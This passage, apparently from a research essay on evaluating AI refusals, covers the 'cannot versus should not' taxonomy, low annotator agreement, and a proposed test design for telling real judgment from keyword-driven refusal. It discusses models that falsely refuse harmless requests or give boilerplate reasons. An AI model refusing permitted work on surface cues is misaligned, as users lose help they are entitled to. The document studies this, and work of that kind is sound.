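Even a correct count of refusals can group very different decisions together. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" refusals include those based on law, privacy, dangerous information or a developer's instructions. "Cannot" refusals arise because the model lacks a skill, a way of producing the output or necessary information, or because the request makes no sense. Some requests belong under both headings, such as asking a text-only model for a graphic image.

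The stock sentence "I can't help with that" expresses inability, though the real reason is usually a prohibition. A safety test that doesn't distinguish the two may count a response as judgment when the model lacked the information to answer, or as a false refusal when the model truthfully says that it can't play a video.

Von Recum and colleagues had four people independently categorise 501 refusals from public training data. All four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases, and in about 10% they chose at least four different categories between them. The researchers attribute the disagreement partly to their selection of unusually varied examples and the poor quality of some of the data, but also to refusals that give no reason, because annotators then had to guess it from the request. The best language model they tested matched the majority's choice 52% of the time.

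### What a better test would control

A test of judgment has to vary harm separately from the cues that usually accompany it. For each topic, researchers could write a harmful and a harmless request, each in alarming and in plain words. They could state the aim outright in one version and leave the model to infer it in another, as Fu and colleagues did, and present every version in two prompt formats. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 prompts per topic. People would need to confirm that each pair of wordings means the same thing, since many of the synonym swaps described earlier changed the request, and the loosest of Xue and colleagues' stepwise rewrites removed details as well as words.

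Scoring the prompts in groups makes shortcuts easier to detect. Each group has four prompts, which pair a harmful or harmless request with alarming or plain wording, and it counts as correct only if the model handles all four correctly. A keyword rule that would score 50% on individual prompts scores zero on groups, and a coin toss scores about 6%. A model that is right on 90% of prompts, with independent errors, scores 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

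Each reply needs separate labels for whether it gave what the user asked for, whether it said it was holding something back, and whether its content was harmful. Researchers could check the judge for the shortcut that Feng and colleagues found by removing the stock sentences from each reply and having the judge score it again. If the harm label changes, the judge was relying on the template.

It is harder to measure whether the reason fits the request. Researchers could show people a reason and four requests, and ask which request the reason was given for. If the reason were boilerplate, people could only guess, and would be right about 25% of the time. But a template with one blank to fill would pass this test easily. For example, the request-specific rationale about counterfeiting in Kim and Kim's training data differs from the generic version only in naming the act.

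A stronger check is to change the fact the reason depends on. Suppose a user asks for a five-star review of a blender they have never used, and the model declines because the review would mislead buyers. The next prompt is the same except that the user has owned the blender for a year and likes it. A model that acted on its stated reason should now write the review. One correct change of response could be luck, so the test would need many such pairs, including some in which the changed fact is irrelevant to the reason and the model should still decline.
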